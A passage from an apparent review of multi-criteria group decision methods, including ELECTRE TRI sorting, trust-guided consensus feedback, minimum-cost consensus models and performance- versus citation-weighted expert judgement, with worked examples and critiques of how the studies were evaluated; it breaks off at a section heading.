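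The method separates the categories with profiles, which are imaginary alternatives on the boundaries between them (*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, 2026). Suppose the profile between the top two categories scores 0.6 on every criterion, and the profile between the bottom two scores 0.3. Income and repayment record each have a weight of 0.4, and collateral has a weight of 0.2. An applicant scores 0.8 on income, 0.7 on repayment record and 0.3 on collateral.

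The concordance index C is the total weight of the criteria on which the applicant is at least as good as the profile. It is 0.8 for the upper profile and 1 for the lower one. Discordance measures how strongly any single criterion speaks against the applicant. In the usual version, the credibility of the claim that the applicant is at least as good as the profile is

$$\rho=C\prod_{j:\,D_j>C}\frac{1-D_j}{1-C}$$

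where D is the discordance on criterion j, from 0 to 1. If the weak collateral has a discordance of 0.9, credibility against the upper profile drops from 0.8 to 0.4. A very bad score can therefore block acceptance even if the applicant does well on everything else, which a weighted sum doesn't allow.

The bank then compares credibility with a cutting level. Assume there is no discordance, so that credibility against the upper profile is 0.8. With a cutting level of 0.75, the applicant goes into "accept". With a level of 0.85, the result depends on which of two rules the bank uses:

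- The pessimistic rule starts at the top and looks for the first profile that the applicant matches or beats. This is the lower one, so the result is "accept with conditions".
- The optimistic rule starts at the bottom and looks for the first profile that is clearly better than the applicant. The upper profile is at least as good only on collateral, which has a weight of 0.2, so no profile qualifies and the result is "accept".

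*Electre Tree* (2020) likewise notes that the two rules can disagree.

*Facilitating Group Decisions through Multicriteria Analysis and Agent Based Modeling* (Rigopoulos, Psarras and colleagues, 2007) deals with decisions in banking, where combining several experts' knowledge can reduce risk. Rigopoulos, Karadimas and Orsoni (2008) applied a related model to a financial classification problem. In this model, the group first combines its members' preferences and then uses the result as input for the sorting method.

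When a group combines its preferences before sorting, a small difference in weights can change an applicant's category. Suppose three loan officers want cutting levels of 0.70, 0.75 and 1.00. The mean is 0.82, so under the pessimistic rule the applicant with a credibility of 0.80 gets a conditional loan. Davis's scheme with k = 5 gives less weight to the strict officer and sets the level at 0.78, so the same applicant gets an unconditional loan. With k = 1 the level is 0.81, and the loan is conditional again. Most applicants are not so close to a boundary, so the choice of weights would not change their category.

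This research group did not always use Davis's scheme. In *Web support system for group collaborative decisions*, Rigopoulos, Psarras and Askounis (2008) combined members' preferences with ordered weighted averaging, which sorts the preferences from highest to lowest and weights each by its position in the list. The median is a simple case, with all the weight on the middle position. Members then rated the outcome, and if acceptance was low, the group redefined the parameters and combined the preferences again. The researchers report that businesses used the system effectively, but this is not evidence for Davis's scheme because the weights depend only on position.

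Damart, Dias and Mousseau (2006) took a different approach to ELECTRE TRI, in which the group discusses how to sort example cases and software infers the method's parameters from those examples. Loan officers may find it easier to agree that a particular applicant deserves a loan than to agree on a cutting level. This approach needs no member weights, but the officers must agree on enough examples.

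### Later uses

The 2012 model became part of Par-GDSS, the web application that Tundjungsari built for Musrenbang, Indonesia's community planning meetings. The application uses the social judgement function when a member fails to reach the required consensus level. Tundjungsari and colleagues also give the leader an advantage outside the formula, since the leader can use all of the system's functions and other citizens can use only some. The tests of the prototype don't show whether the discounts improve a ranking.

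Pape's software relies much less on the scheme, because it only suggests what to discuss next. It picks the options whose agreed scores would rule out the most alternatives. In simulated decisions with one winner, the group had to settle 45% fewer options this way than when it discussed them in random order. Those simulations used the median as the prediction, not Davis's scheme.

The prediction didn't have to be very accurate. The saving was 49% when the simulated group's agreed scores tended to be near the prediction, and still 41% when they were equally likely to fall anywhere between the lowest and highest individual scores. Choosing topics for discussion is therefore a fairly safe use for a scheme that may be wrong about individual cases. The members of the hiring panel thought it would have been inappropriate to let an automatic average choose the candidates.

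### A checklist for auditing a socially weighted result

An analyst can do most of these checks in a spreadsheet, provided that the group keeps everyone's original scores:

1. Check that each member's criterion weights add up to 1. Correct them before measuring any distances.
2. Calculate the result with equal weights and with the median. If the winner is the same, the group doesn't need to argue about the social weights.
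3. Rescale the member weights to add up to 1 for each alternative. If this changes the winner, find out whether the original formula was penalising disagreement, and whether the group wanted it to.
4. Vary the constant, starting from 0, and report the value at which the winner changes. Give the units of the scores as well.
5. Apply both equal and social weights to the scores from before and after any revision. The four results show whether the weighting or the revision changed the winner, or whether either would have been enough.
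6. If the model has a leader, put each of the other members in that position in turn.
7. Ask members who revised their scores what changed their minds, especially if their new scores match the leader's.

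## Asking members to revise: feedback rounds guided by trust

A group whose consensus level is too low can change the members' weights or use feedback rounds to ask some members to change their scores. In each round, a program or a moderator finds the scores furthest from the rest, advises the members who gave them, and measures consensus again after they respond. If trust guides the feedback, the advice comes mainly from colleagues the member trusts, on the theory that people follow such advice more willingly.

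### One round, step by step

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe require a consensus level of 0.80 on each alternative. Y passes with 0.98 and X fails with 0.67, so the program looks for the scores causing the disagreement. Liu, Liang and colleagues, in *A knowledge coverage-based trust propagation for recommendation mechanism*, narrow the search in three steps, following a 2007 model by Herrera-Viedma and colleagues. The first step measures how close each member is to the others over all alternatives. Ana gets 0.84, Ben 0.87 and Chloe 0.76, so only Chloe falls short. The second step finds the alternative on which Chloe is too far from the others, which is X (0.55, against 0.97 for Y). The third step checks each criterion, and both of her scores for X fail, with 0.50 on cost and 0.60 on safety.

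Chloe then receives advice. The usual update is

$$x'=(1-d)\,x+d\,a$$

where x is her old score, a is the advice, and d is the share of the gap that she closes. Chloe gave Ben 0.3 of her trust and Ana 0.1, so Ben's scores make up three-quarters of the advice, which is 0.35 for cost and 0.60 for safety. With d = 0.5, her cost score drops from 0.8 to 0.575 and her safety score from 1.0 to 0.8. Her overall value for X falls to 0.688, halfway between 0.90 and the advised 0.475.

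| | Chloe on X | Consensus on X | Group mean for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 0.900 | 0.67 | 0.600 |
| After advice weighted by trust | 0.688 | 0.81 | 0.529 |
| After advice from the plain mean of the other two | 0.675 | 0.82 | 0.525 |

The group has passed its threshold and can stop. Y now wins with 0.59, although X was ahead before the round and nobody has learned anything new about either bridge. If X was really worth 0.90, the error of the group mean has risen from 0.30 to 0.37. If Chloe had misread the cost scale and X was worth 0.45, the error has fallen from 0.15 to 0.08. The consensus level rises by the same amount in both cases, so the group can't tell from it whether the error has risen or fallen.

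### What trust adds to the advice

In the example, advice from the plain mean produces slightly more agreement than advice weighted by trust, because Chloe trusts Ben more and his opinion is closer to hers. The argument for using trust has to be that Chloe is more likely to accept the advice, though the difference can be small. Trust-weighted advice produces at least as much agreement if she closes half the gap to it but would close no more than 47% of the gap to the plain mean.

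Liu, Liang and colleagues object that earlier systems forced outliers to accept the average of the other members, and they argue that people take advice from those they trust. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They say social networks such as Twitter show it, and cite a 2013 paper about a model for generating artificial social networks.

In their example, five experts choose a cloud service, with a threshold of 0.80. The fifth expert's level is 0.784, and that expert gets advice on six of 16 judgements. If the expert accepts all of it, with d = 0.5, the level rises to 0.834. The other four experts' levels also rise by about 0.01 each, though they change none of their judgements.

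The example also shows how little trust can matter. Liu, Liang and colleagues weight the advice by a mix of stated trust and closeness of opinion. The fifth expert ends at 0.8328 with closeness alone and at 0.8337 with stated trust alone. The results are so close because this expert trusts the other four experts about equally.

One formula in this method is worth checking before programming it. The method sorts colleagues from most to least trusted and uses a function Q to turn their order into weights. The printed function, Q(r) = r², would give the most trusted colleague 7% of the weight and the least trusted 42%, although the method is meant to give trusted colleagues more weight. The printed advice is within 0.002 of what Q(r) = √r produces, and that function gives the most trusted colleague 51%.

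### Personalised acceptance

Using a single value of d means assuming that every member is equally open to advice on every subject. Chloe might accept the advice on cost, where she has no special knowledge, but reject it on safety because she has read the inspection report. Her value for X would then be 0.79 and the consensus level 0.74. The group would miss its threshold, but its assessment would still reflect what she learned from the report.

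Some models give each member a separate d. *Twofold Personalized Feedback Mechanism for Social Network Consensus*, by Wu and colleagues, does this by looking for the values that bring the group to consensus at the lowest total adjustment cost. The result is how far the group needs Chloe to move, which may be further than she is willing to go.

In *Social network group decision making*, Liu, Xu and colleagues use members' confidence to decide which judgements they should revise. Members compare alternatives in pairs and say how sure they are of each comparison. In each round, every member replaces the comparison they are least sure of with the one given by the colleague they trust most. If Chloe is unsure about cost, she copies Ben's 0.4 for cost and keeps her own value of 1.0 for safety. Her value for X becomes 0.70 and the consensus level reaches exactly 0.80. This is the most sensible of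 the variants because members give up only the judgements they doubt.

Members in this model also copy their colleague's confidence. The third expert in the example starts with a strong preference for the third alternative over the fourth (0.9, where 0.5 is neutral) but has low confidence in it. After one round, the expert's preference is 0.3, in favour of the fourth alternative, with very high confidence. The expert has no new evidence to justify that confidence, and confident members get more weight in the next round.

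*Fuzzy Information Evolution with Three-Way Decision in Social Network Group Decision-Making* allows for hesitation. Members always listen to someone whose opinion is within a distance α of their own and never to someone at a distance of β or more. In between, they listen with probability

$$p=e^{-\lambda(\text{distance}-\alpha)}$$

Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and λ is 5. Chloe is 0.5 away from Ana on X and ignores her. She is 0.4 away from Ben and has a 22% chance of listening to him. This is more realistic than assuming that she always moves, though the model leaves out any arguments Ben might use to persuade her.

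### Moving as little as possible

Instead of advising members round by round, an analyst can calculate the smallest set of changes that would reach the threshold. If x̄ is a member's revised score, c the cost of moving that member by one unit, and η the required consensus level, the problem is

$$\min\sum_i c_i\,|\bar x_i-x_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad CL(\bar x)\ge\eta$$

When all the costs are equal, this is a minimum-adjustment model. When they differ, it is a minimum-cost model. For X and a threshold of 0.80, the highest and lowest scores can be no more than 0.30 apart, and there are several ways to get there:

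| Changes on X | Total adjustment | Fairness index | Group mean for X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe to 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.533 | Y |
| Ana to 0.50, Chloe to 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.600 | X |
| Ana to 0.50, Ben to 0.60, Chloe to 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.633 | X |
| Ana to 0.60, Ben to 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.700 | X |

The first two rows tie for the smallest total adjustment but lead to different winners. Software may report only one of them, so an analyst should check for ties before presenting the result.

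The costs matter just as much. If moving Chloe costs three times as much as moving the others, the last row becomes the lowest-cost solution and she doesn't have to move. Members who persuade the analyst that their opinions are costly to change can therefore make everyone else move toward them.

The fairness index in the table comes from *A multi-objective optimization consensus model for large-scale group decision-making* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2026). It equals 1 when every member bears the same adjustment cost. This is an odd idea of fairness, because the third row scores 1 even though Ben changes a score that wasn't preventing consensus.

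Chen and colleagues look for solutions that combine low cost, high fairness and high consensus. In their example, 20 experts choose a site for a solar power plant, starting from a consensus level of 0.873 with a threshold of 0.90. Of the ten solutions they list, the one with the lowest cost (0.90) reaches a consensus level of 0.918 and a fairness of 0.64. They choose one with almost twice the cost (1.74), which reaches a consensus level of 0.960 and a fairness of 0.90, so part of the extra cost goes to consensus beyond the threshold. On average, the chosen solution moves members 69% of the way towards the average of their subgroup.

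### Trust that changes between rounds

Trust may change as members see how others respond. Chen and colleagues update it based on how similar members' scores are. If two members' similarity is above 0.90, their trust in each other rises. If it is between 0.70 and 0.90, trust falls, and if it is below 0.70, trust stays the same.

This rule can reduce trust in a member who makes a concession. If Ben's trust in Chloe is 0.40 and the rule is applied to X alone, their similarity of 0.60 before the round leaves his trust unchanged. After she moves to 0.688, their similarity rises to 0.81 and his trust drops to 0.14. At a similarity of 0.72, his trust would be negative, at −0.14. A rule under which trust never falls when similarity rises would avoid both problems.

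Even a well-behaved rule of this kind would treat agreement as a reason for trust. Chen and colleagues also use trust and similarity to set the members' weights, so members who hold out, even if they are right, lose influence to those who move towards the others.

The three-way model changes the connections between members. It may add a link between two members with similar opinions or remove one between members whose opinions differ too much. This describes how people on social media drift apart. In a committee, cutting the link between Ana and Chloe would remove the conversation most likely to reveal why they disagree.

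### Clustering large groups

A group of 20 has 190 pairs of members, and a moderator can't discuss every difference. Models for large groups therefore sort members into subgroups and treat each subgroup almost like a single member. Recent models tend to sort by both trust and similarity of opinion, because sorting by trust alone can put friends with opposite opinions together, and sorting by similarity alone doesn't account for who listens to whom. Chen and colleagues sort their 20 experts this way into four subgroups, and into three after the revision. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Wheat Cultivation Suitability Evaluation with Stripe Rust Disease*, allow subgroups to overlap, because an expert may belong to one group by training and another by workplace.

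Clustering can also hide disagreement. Chen and colleagues compare each member with the average of their own subgroup, then combine the results into a consensus level for the whole group. Suppose ten members give an alternative 0.20, ten give it 0.80, and each set of ten forms a subgroup. Every member matches their subgroup's average, so the consensus level is 1 and the method triggers no feedback. Comparing all pairs of members instead gives a level of 0.68. A group that uses clustering should therefore also measure the distance between subgroups.

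*Machine-assisted adaptive feedback consensus method for large-scale group decision making* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing members with the whole group. Its 20 experts form five subgroups of two to seven people. Each round, the program picks the subgroup with the lowest consensus level and advises its members on every score that falls short. The advice is the group's average, so it isn't tailored to the person receiving it, though trust does affect the subgroups and the weights.

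### Learning how far to move people

Choosing d is difficult because large steps overrule people's opinions and small ones take many rounds. Yu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to choose it, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually chooses the actions that earn more reward more often.

Before each round, the program gets the distances from the group's average, the current consensus level, the effect of the previous step and the recent trend in opinions. One neural network proposes a value of d, and a second estimates its long-run reward. The reward rises with consensus (default weight 0.5) and with how much members keep of their original opinions (0.3), and falls with each extra round (0.2).

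In an example about emergency plans for a rainstorm around Beijing, the consensus level started at 0.860 and the threshold was 0.90. The program started with a gentle d = 0.22 and raised it every round, to 0.59 in the last. The group passed the threshold after six rounds, while two earlier methods needed seven and eight.

Yu and colleagues also ran larger simulations. With 50 simulated experts, averaged over ten runs, the results were:

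| How the method sets d | Rounds | Share of opinion preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 6.2 | 0.68 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 8.4 | 0.63 |
| Rising steadily | 10.5 | 0.61 |
| Random, between 0.1 and 0.3 | 12.4 | 0.76 |

In the simulation, the learned policy beats the fixed and rising steps on both measures. Random small steps preserve more of the experts' opinions but take twice as many rounds. A gap of about one round, as in the rainstorm example, means little, because two sets of runs of the same method with 200 experts averaged 6.9 and 7.5 rounds.

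Even with learning, someone still has to decide how much weight to give consensus, the number of rounds and preserving members' opinions. When Yu and colleagues raised the weight on consensus to 0.7 and cut the weight on rounds to 0.1, the process took 5.2 rounds and preserved 0.65 of members' opinions. With equal weights of 0.4 on consensus and on preserving opinions, it took 7.0 rounds and preserved 0.72. They suggest settings like the second for decisions that aren't urgent. That advice would apply to a bridge committee, which usually has time for another meeting.

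### What the comparisons measure

Papers in this field mostly compare methods by the number of rounds, the amount of adjustment and the final consensus level. The number of rounds depends heavily on the size of the steps. Suppose the group wants a consensus level of 0.90 on X and only Chloe revises, so she has to come down to 0.55 or lower. After k rounds, her remaining distance from the advice is

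$$(1-d)^k\times 0.425$$

She needs seven rounds with d = 0.25, three with d = 0.5 and one with d = 0.9, and she ends at 0.52 or 0.53 each time. The group's decision is the same in all three cases, so fewer rounds only mean that she is asked to change more in each one.

Comparisons can also favour a method through the choice of consensus measure. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that their method raised consensus from 0.536 to 0.747 in four rounds, while a 2012 method by Wu and Xu reached 0.612 in six. Part of that gap arises because their measure also counts members' confidence, which their method changes along with preferences but the 2012 method leaves fixed.

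They also compare the two methods at the level of consensus that the rival method reached. Their method reached that level in one round and changed at most 13% of any expert's entries, compared with 38% for the rival. The share of entries changed is more informative than the number of rounds because it shows how much of their original opinions members had to give up to reach the same consensus.

These papers omit the most useful comparison, which is between the decisions before and after the revisions. The published figures allow it in three cases. In the rainstorm example, the group's scores before the first round rank all four plans in the same order as its scores after the sixth. In the cloud service example, averaging the original scores with equal weights puts the same service first. In the example by Liu, Xu and colleagues, the second alternative wins both before and after the revisions,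 although the fourth rises from last place to within 0.004 of it.

The revisions left the winner unchanged. A group can avoid asking for revisions that don't affect the winner by first checking whether any plausible revision would change it. The bridge committee would find that it needs to talk, because moving Chloe changes the winner. Member 2's revision also changed the winner in the 2012 example of five community projects.

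### Simulated members and assumed willingness

None of these results comes from observing real people revise their opinions. Yu and colleagues simulated the experts in their rainstorm study, although the storm was real and the criterion weights came from more than 50,000 posts on the social network Weibo. The cloud service experts and their scores are invented. Chen and colleagues suppose that a local government has invited 20 experts. The members in the three-way model are simulated drones.

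Xu and colleagues say wheat pathologists are scarce in many regions, so they have an AI model, Claude 3.7, play pathologists with different backgrounds and score real photographs of diseased wheat from four countries. They also simulate the experts' trust in one another and the cost of changing their opinions. The method may help produce disease ratings, but it provides no evidence about how much a real pathologist would change their opinion because another disagreed.

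Part of the rise in consensus therefore comes from how the simulations are set up. If the program moves Chloe halfway towards the others whenever it advises her, consensus has to rise. In the solar plant example, moving the experts 69% of the way to their subgroups' averages reduces disagreement within the subgroups by 68%, as expected from the arithmetic. The rise in consensus is therefore not separate evidence of how well the method works.

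A simulation that sets d = 0.5 for trusted advice and d = 0.2 for other advice will show that trust speeds up consensus, because it is built on the assumption that members accept advice more readily from people they trust. A proper test would give real members the same advice, tell some that it came from colleagues they trust and others that it was the group's average, and record how far they moved.

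A fixed d also oversimplifies how people use advice. In Yaniv and Milyavsky's study, people tended to drop the opinions furthest from their own. Feedback rounds advise the members with the most distant opinions, so these members would ignore much of the advice.

### Members who refuse to move

If Chloe keeps her 0.90, the consensus level on X stays at 0.67 no matter how many rounds the group runs. This is one reason to set a maximum number of rounds, which Liu, Xu and colleagues put at six. After the last round, the group has to decide without consensus or treat Chloe differently.

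Researchers call refusal "non-cooperative behaviour", which Liu, Xu and colleagues describe as negative behaviour that protects personal interests or those of an alliance. That definition assumes a motive the program can't observe. Chloe may be protecting her brother's firm, or she may be the only one who has read the inspection report. In either case, the program records an unchanged score of 0.90.

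Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Fuzzy Information Evolution with Three-Way Decision in Social Network Group Decision-Making* describes a model that identifies uncooperative members with a cooperation index, then applies two-way feedback intended to change their behaviour. Yu and colleagues describe one that lets members leave the process and delegate their say. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Liu, Song and colleagues, designed to maximise members' satisfaction while accounting for how agreeable they are.

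The group can also reduce the weight of members who refuse to revise. If it halves Chloe's weight relative to the others, the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. X falls to 0.54 and Y wins, just as if she had given in. Reducing a member's weight is reasonable if they lie about the figures. But if refusing to revise automatically reduces a member's weight, members learn that they will lose influence by defending an unpopular judgement, even a correct one.

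Delegation is better, as long as it is voluntary and Chloe chooses who takes over her say. But the group should first ask her for the reason behind her score and show it to Ana and Ben. If the reason is good, Ana and Ben should revise their scores instead.

### Pressure on minorities

Even without penalties, feedback puts pressure on minorities because only outliers are asked to reconsider. A tiny difference in consensus level can also determine who is asked. In the rainstorm example, all five subgroups started below the threshold. The program would select the second subgroup to revise first because its consensus level was 0.8487, while the first subgroup's was 0.8489.

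Repeated rounds add to the pressure. With d = 0.5, each revision removes half of the remaining difference, so a member who accepts the same advice three times has given up 88% of the original difference. A group should measure how far people have moved from their first scores, as well as from the previous round, and agree on a limit in advance.

Chen and colleagues warn that members may resist a formal consensus if it favours a few authorities too heavily and ignores ordinary members. They address this with the fairness index, while Xu and colleagues balance fairness against the cost of adjustment. Sharing the adjustment helps when one person would otherwise have to make all the changes, but less so when the minority's opinion reflects a need that others don't have. For example, a wheelchair user who gives a low score to a bridge with steps shouldn't have to move that score towards the others',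 however evenly the group divides the adjustment.

For such judgements, the group can let members keep their scores without penalty and record the disagreement next to the result. It can also send the minority's reasons to the majority before asking anyone for new scores. The consensus level may stay below the threshold with either remedy, accurately reflecting the group's disagreement.

### Blind trust and missing trust

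Advice guided by trust can pass on the errors of the colleagues who supply it. Ben provides three-quarters of Chloe's advice. If he took his cost scores from an old price list, she will adopt part of his mistake, and the consensus level will rise because two people now share it.

Li and colleagues call this kind of problem "trust risk". It arises when a member's standing in the network doesn't match their credibility, so the group trusts some people blindly and gives others less trust than they deserve. In their remedy, a third party monitors the members and rates them on qualities such as competence, consistency, fairness, integrity and receptivity.

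The method ranks members by weight twice, once using the monitor's ratings alone and once using those ratings combined with trust from the network. A large gap between a member's two positions indicates a risk. If the group's total risk is too high, the monitor raises the trust ratings of members with too little trust and lowers the ratings of those with too much. It also advises the members with too much trust to revise their judgements towards those of a highly credible member.

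In simulations, Li and colleagues found that this sped up consensus and made the group more likely to resolve its conflicts. They also found that trust risk became more obvious as groups grew. But they assume that the monitor is impartial and has detailed knowledge of members' information and performance in every round. A committee with such a monitor could use the monitor's competence ratings as weights and wouldn't need to ask members whom they trust.

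Including receptivity in the ratings is also risky. A member who ignores good arguments is less credible, but a monitor who sees only the scores may mistake a well-founded refusal for stubbornness. Chloe would then lose credibility for keeping her 0.90, and the others would be advised to trust her less.

An easier safeguard is to attach evidence to the advice. The program could show Ben's price list and its date to Chloe, instead of telling her that people she trusts put the cost score at 0.35. She could then judge the source herself, and so could Ana, who might otherwise have taken the same figure on trust.

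## Are socially weighted judgements more accurate than plain averages?

Researchers need questions whose true answers they know to test whether a weighting rule makes judgements more accurate. This rules out most work on trust networks, because a simulated group can reach a consensus level of 1 on a wrong figure. In most of the remaining tests, people estimate a single quantity, such as a radiation dose or the number of sweets in a jar. Weights based on tested performance do well in these tests, but those based on standing among colleagues sometimes beat a plain average and sometimes do much worse.

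### Performance weighting

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, weights experts by their performance on a test. The analyst adds calibration questions (also called seed variables) from the experts' field, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values that they judge the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Some studies also ask for the 25% and 75% values.

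The first score is statistical accuracy, or calibration. If Ben's ranges are realistic, the truth should fall below his lowest value on 5% of the questions, above his highest on 5%, and in each of the two ranges between them on 45%. Let p be these expected shares, s the shares that actually occur, and N the number of questions. His score is

$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2N\sum_{b=1}^{4}s_b\ln\frac{s_b}{p_b}\right)$$

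where χ² with three degrees of freedom is a standard statistical distribution. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. On 20 questions, the truth should fall outside Ben's outer values about twice. If it does so four times, twice on each side, and the other 16 answers split evenly, he scores 0.62. If it does so ten times, five on each side, he scores 0.0001.

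Ben could keep his calibration score high by giving very wide ranges. The second score, information, therefore rewards answers that are more concentrated than a spread-out background distribution. His weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if his calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined judgement the best score.

Calibration usually affects the product of calibration and information more than information does, because it varies much more between experts. On a panel about how radioactive material disperses in air, calibration scores ranged from 0.00000008 to 0.14, while information scores ranged only from 0.56 to 0.96. The best-calibrated of the eight experts was the least informative but still had the highest combined score.

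The model also avoids a weakness of stated self-trust. In the long run, experts maximise their expected score only by giving their real beliefs, so they lose weight if they claim too much certainty. But the cut-off can leave very few experts with any weight. In a Dutch study of dike failure, one of 17 experts got all the weight.

### Citations as a cheaper source of weights

Performance weighting takes time, so Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, tested whether the experts' standing in their field could replace it. They used seven panels of four to eight experts from a European and American study of the consequences of nuclear accidents. Each panel had answered between 8 and 55 calibration questions.

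An expert's network weight depended on how many papers by the other panel members cited that expert's work. This is the same idea as counting the trust each member receives. Cooke and colleagues excluded self-citations, which usually outnumbered citations from the rest of the panel.

The table gives the scores of the combined judgements. Higher is better, and the combined score is calibration multiplied by information.

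| Panel | Calibration: equal | Calibration: citations | Calibration: performance | Combined: equal | Combined: citations | Combined: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.389 | 0.015 | 0.0005 | 0.169 |
| Internal dose | 0.113 | 0.071 | 0.832 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.644 |
| Soil and plants | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
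| Animals | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.757 | 0.199 | 0.285 | 0.840 |
| Wet deposition | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.256 | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.103 |
| Dry deposition | 0.002 | 0.399 | 0.659 | 0.0003 | 0.061 | 0.118 |
| Dispersion | 0.259 | 0.355 | 0.859 | 0.064 | 0.124 | 0.382 |

Cooke and colleagues say that citation weights beat equal weights on four of the seven panels. The combined scores show five wins, but one is on the soil and plants panel, where every rule failed. Even five wins out of seven is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least five heads in seven tosses 23% of the time. The sizes of the wins and losses are more informative. Citation weights scored over 200 times higher than equal weights on dry deposition and about 30 times lower on early health effects.

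The early health panel shows how concentrating weight can do harm. None of its seven experts had a calibration score above 0.0004, yet the equal-weighted combination scored 0.09. Averaging their distributions produced wider ranges, which partly offset their overconfidence. Citation weights gave 87% of the influence to three experts and none to the one with the highest combined score. Removing that expert reduced the calibration of the performance-weighted judgement from 0.39 to 0.02.

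Citation weights can also improve accuracy without favouring the best expert. On wet deposition, the expert with the highest score was not cited by the others and so received no weight, but the citation-weighted result was still much better than the equal-weighted one. Accuracy depends on how the errors of the experts with weight combine, which citation counts don't measure.

Performance weights scored best on every panel, but the comparison is biased towards them because the same calibration questions were used both to set the weights and to score the result. A fairer test would set the weights on some questions and score them on others. The comparison between citation and equal weights doesn't have this problem, since neither rule uses the answers to the calibration questions.

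Citations are only a proxy for trust. They favour older scientists, who have had more time to publish. A scientist may cite a paper to criticise it, or for a measurement method, without trusting its author's estimates. The citation count also ignores who cites whom, so it can't give extra weight to a citation from a well-regarded colleague. Asking the experts directly whom they trusted might have worked better or worse.

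### Rewarding the right answer can reward overconfidence

Cooke and colleagues also tested likelihood weights, though on five other studies, which covered option trading, groundwater, dikes and air pollution. An expert's likelihood weight is proportional to the probability they gave to what happened. This encourages experts to exaggerate, although it seems like a natural way to reward good predictions.

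Suppose the true value is 15. One expert thinks there is a 20% chance that it lies between 10 and 20, and another thinks there is a 20% chance that it lies between 10 and 50. The first expert's range is a quarter as wide, so it assigns four times the probability density to 15, and that expert gets four times the weight. Experts therefore maximise their expected weight by claiming near-certainty about the value they think most likely, however unsure they are.

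Likelihoods multiply over many questions, so small differences become enormous. In the dike study, two of the 17 experts shared nearly all the weight. Likelihood weights performed better than equal weights in three of the five studies and worse than performance weights in all five. A group that tests its members therefore also needs a good scoring rule.

### Experts who agreed about who was expert

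For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. Participants first described their experience to each other, then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on a test. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed the answers with a facilitator, and answered again in private.

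The table gives the correlations, with signs set so that a positive number in the last two columns means higher-rated experts were more accurate.

| Workshop | Experts compared | Self-rating and peer rating | Peer rating and accuracy, before discussion | Peer rating and accuracy, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.68 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.68 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
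| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The experts' self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. But none of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant.

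Peer ratings may still contain a little information about accuracy. The workshops were small, and eight of the 12 correlations between ratings and accuracy are clearly positive. Weighted by workshop size, the correlations average about 0.18 both before and after discussion. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

The members' ratings agree with each other, and people tended to rate themselves slightly lower than their colleagues did. Everyone may be relying on the same visible signs of seniority, so neither pattern shows that a trust table is accurate, though both would probably impress an analyst.

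Discussion was more useful than status. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops, and the group average after discussion was at least about as accurate as the highest-rated person in all but the risk analysis workshop, where that person was slightly more accurate. However, this compares the group after discussion with an individual before it, so part of the group's advantage comes from the discussion. Burgman and colleagues didn't calculate an average weighted by the peer ratings, which would have been the most direct test of social weighting.

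### Networks of estimators

Weights can also emerge while people communicate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied this with online groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of people in a photograph who wore hats. They then saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and could revise their own answer twice.

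In decentralised groups, each person was connected to four others. In centralised groups, one randomly chosen person was connected to everyone, and the other 39 saw only that person's answers. In isolated control groups, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table shows the distance between the group's mean and the truth, in standard deviations of the first answers.

| Condition | Error before | Error after |
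|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person on the truth's side of the mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The decentralised groups cut their error by about 11%, and 12 of the 13 improved. In the centralised groups, the result depended on whether the central person's estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth. It was in 30 of 57 estimates, only slightly more often than expected by chance. A group that elects a leader by reputation runs a similar risk unless people with better reputations are also more accurate.

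The mean estimate in decentralised groups improved because people with worse estimates revised more, so those with better ones kept more influence. If everyone had given their own answer the same weight, averaging would have left the mean unchanged. Resisting revision helped here because the people who did so tended to be more accurate, but a member who overstates their self-trust gains the same influence without being right.

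A fixed weight for each member would not have reproduced this gain. People who were accurate on one question were hardly more likely to be accurate on another, with average correlations of 0.04 and 0.03 for the two types of question. The link between error and revision also held when Becker, Brackbill and Centola compared different answers by the same person, so people seem to have had some sense of which of their answers were good. Differences in skill may be more stable among specialists, but a group would need to test that before relying on it.

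### Informal discussion

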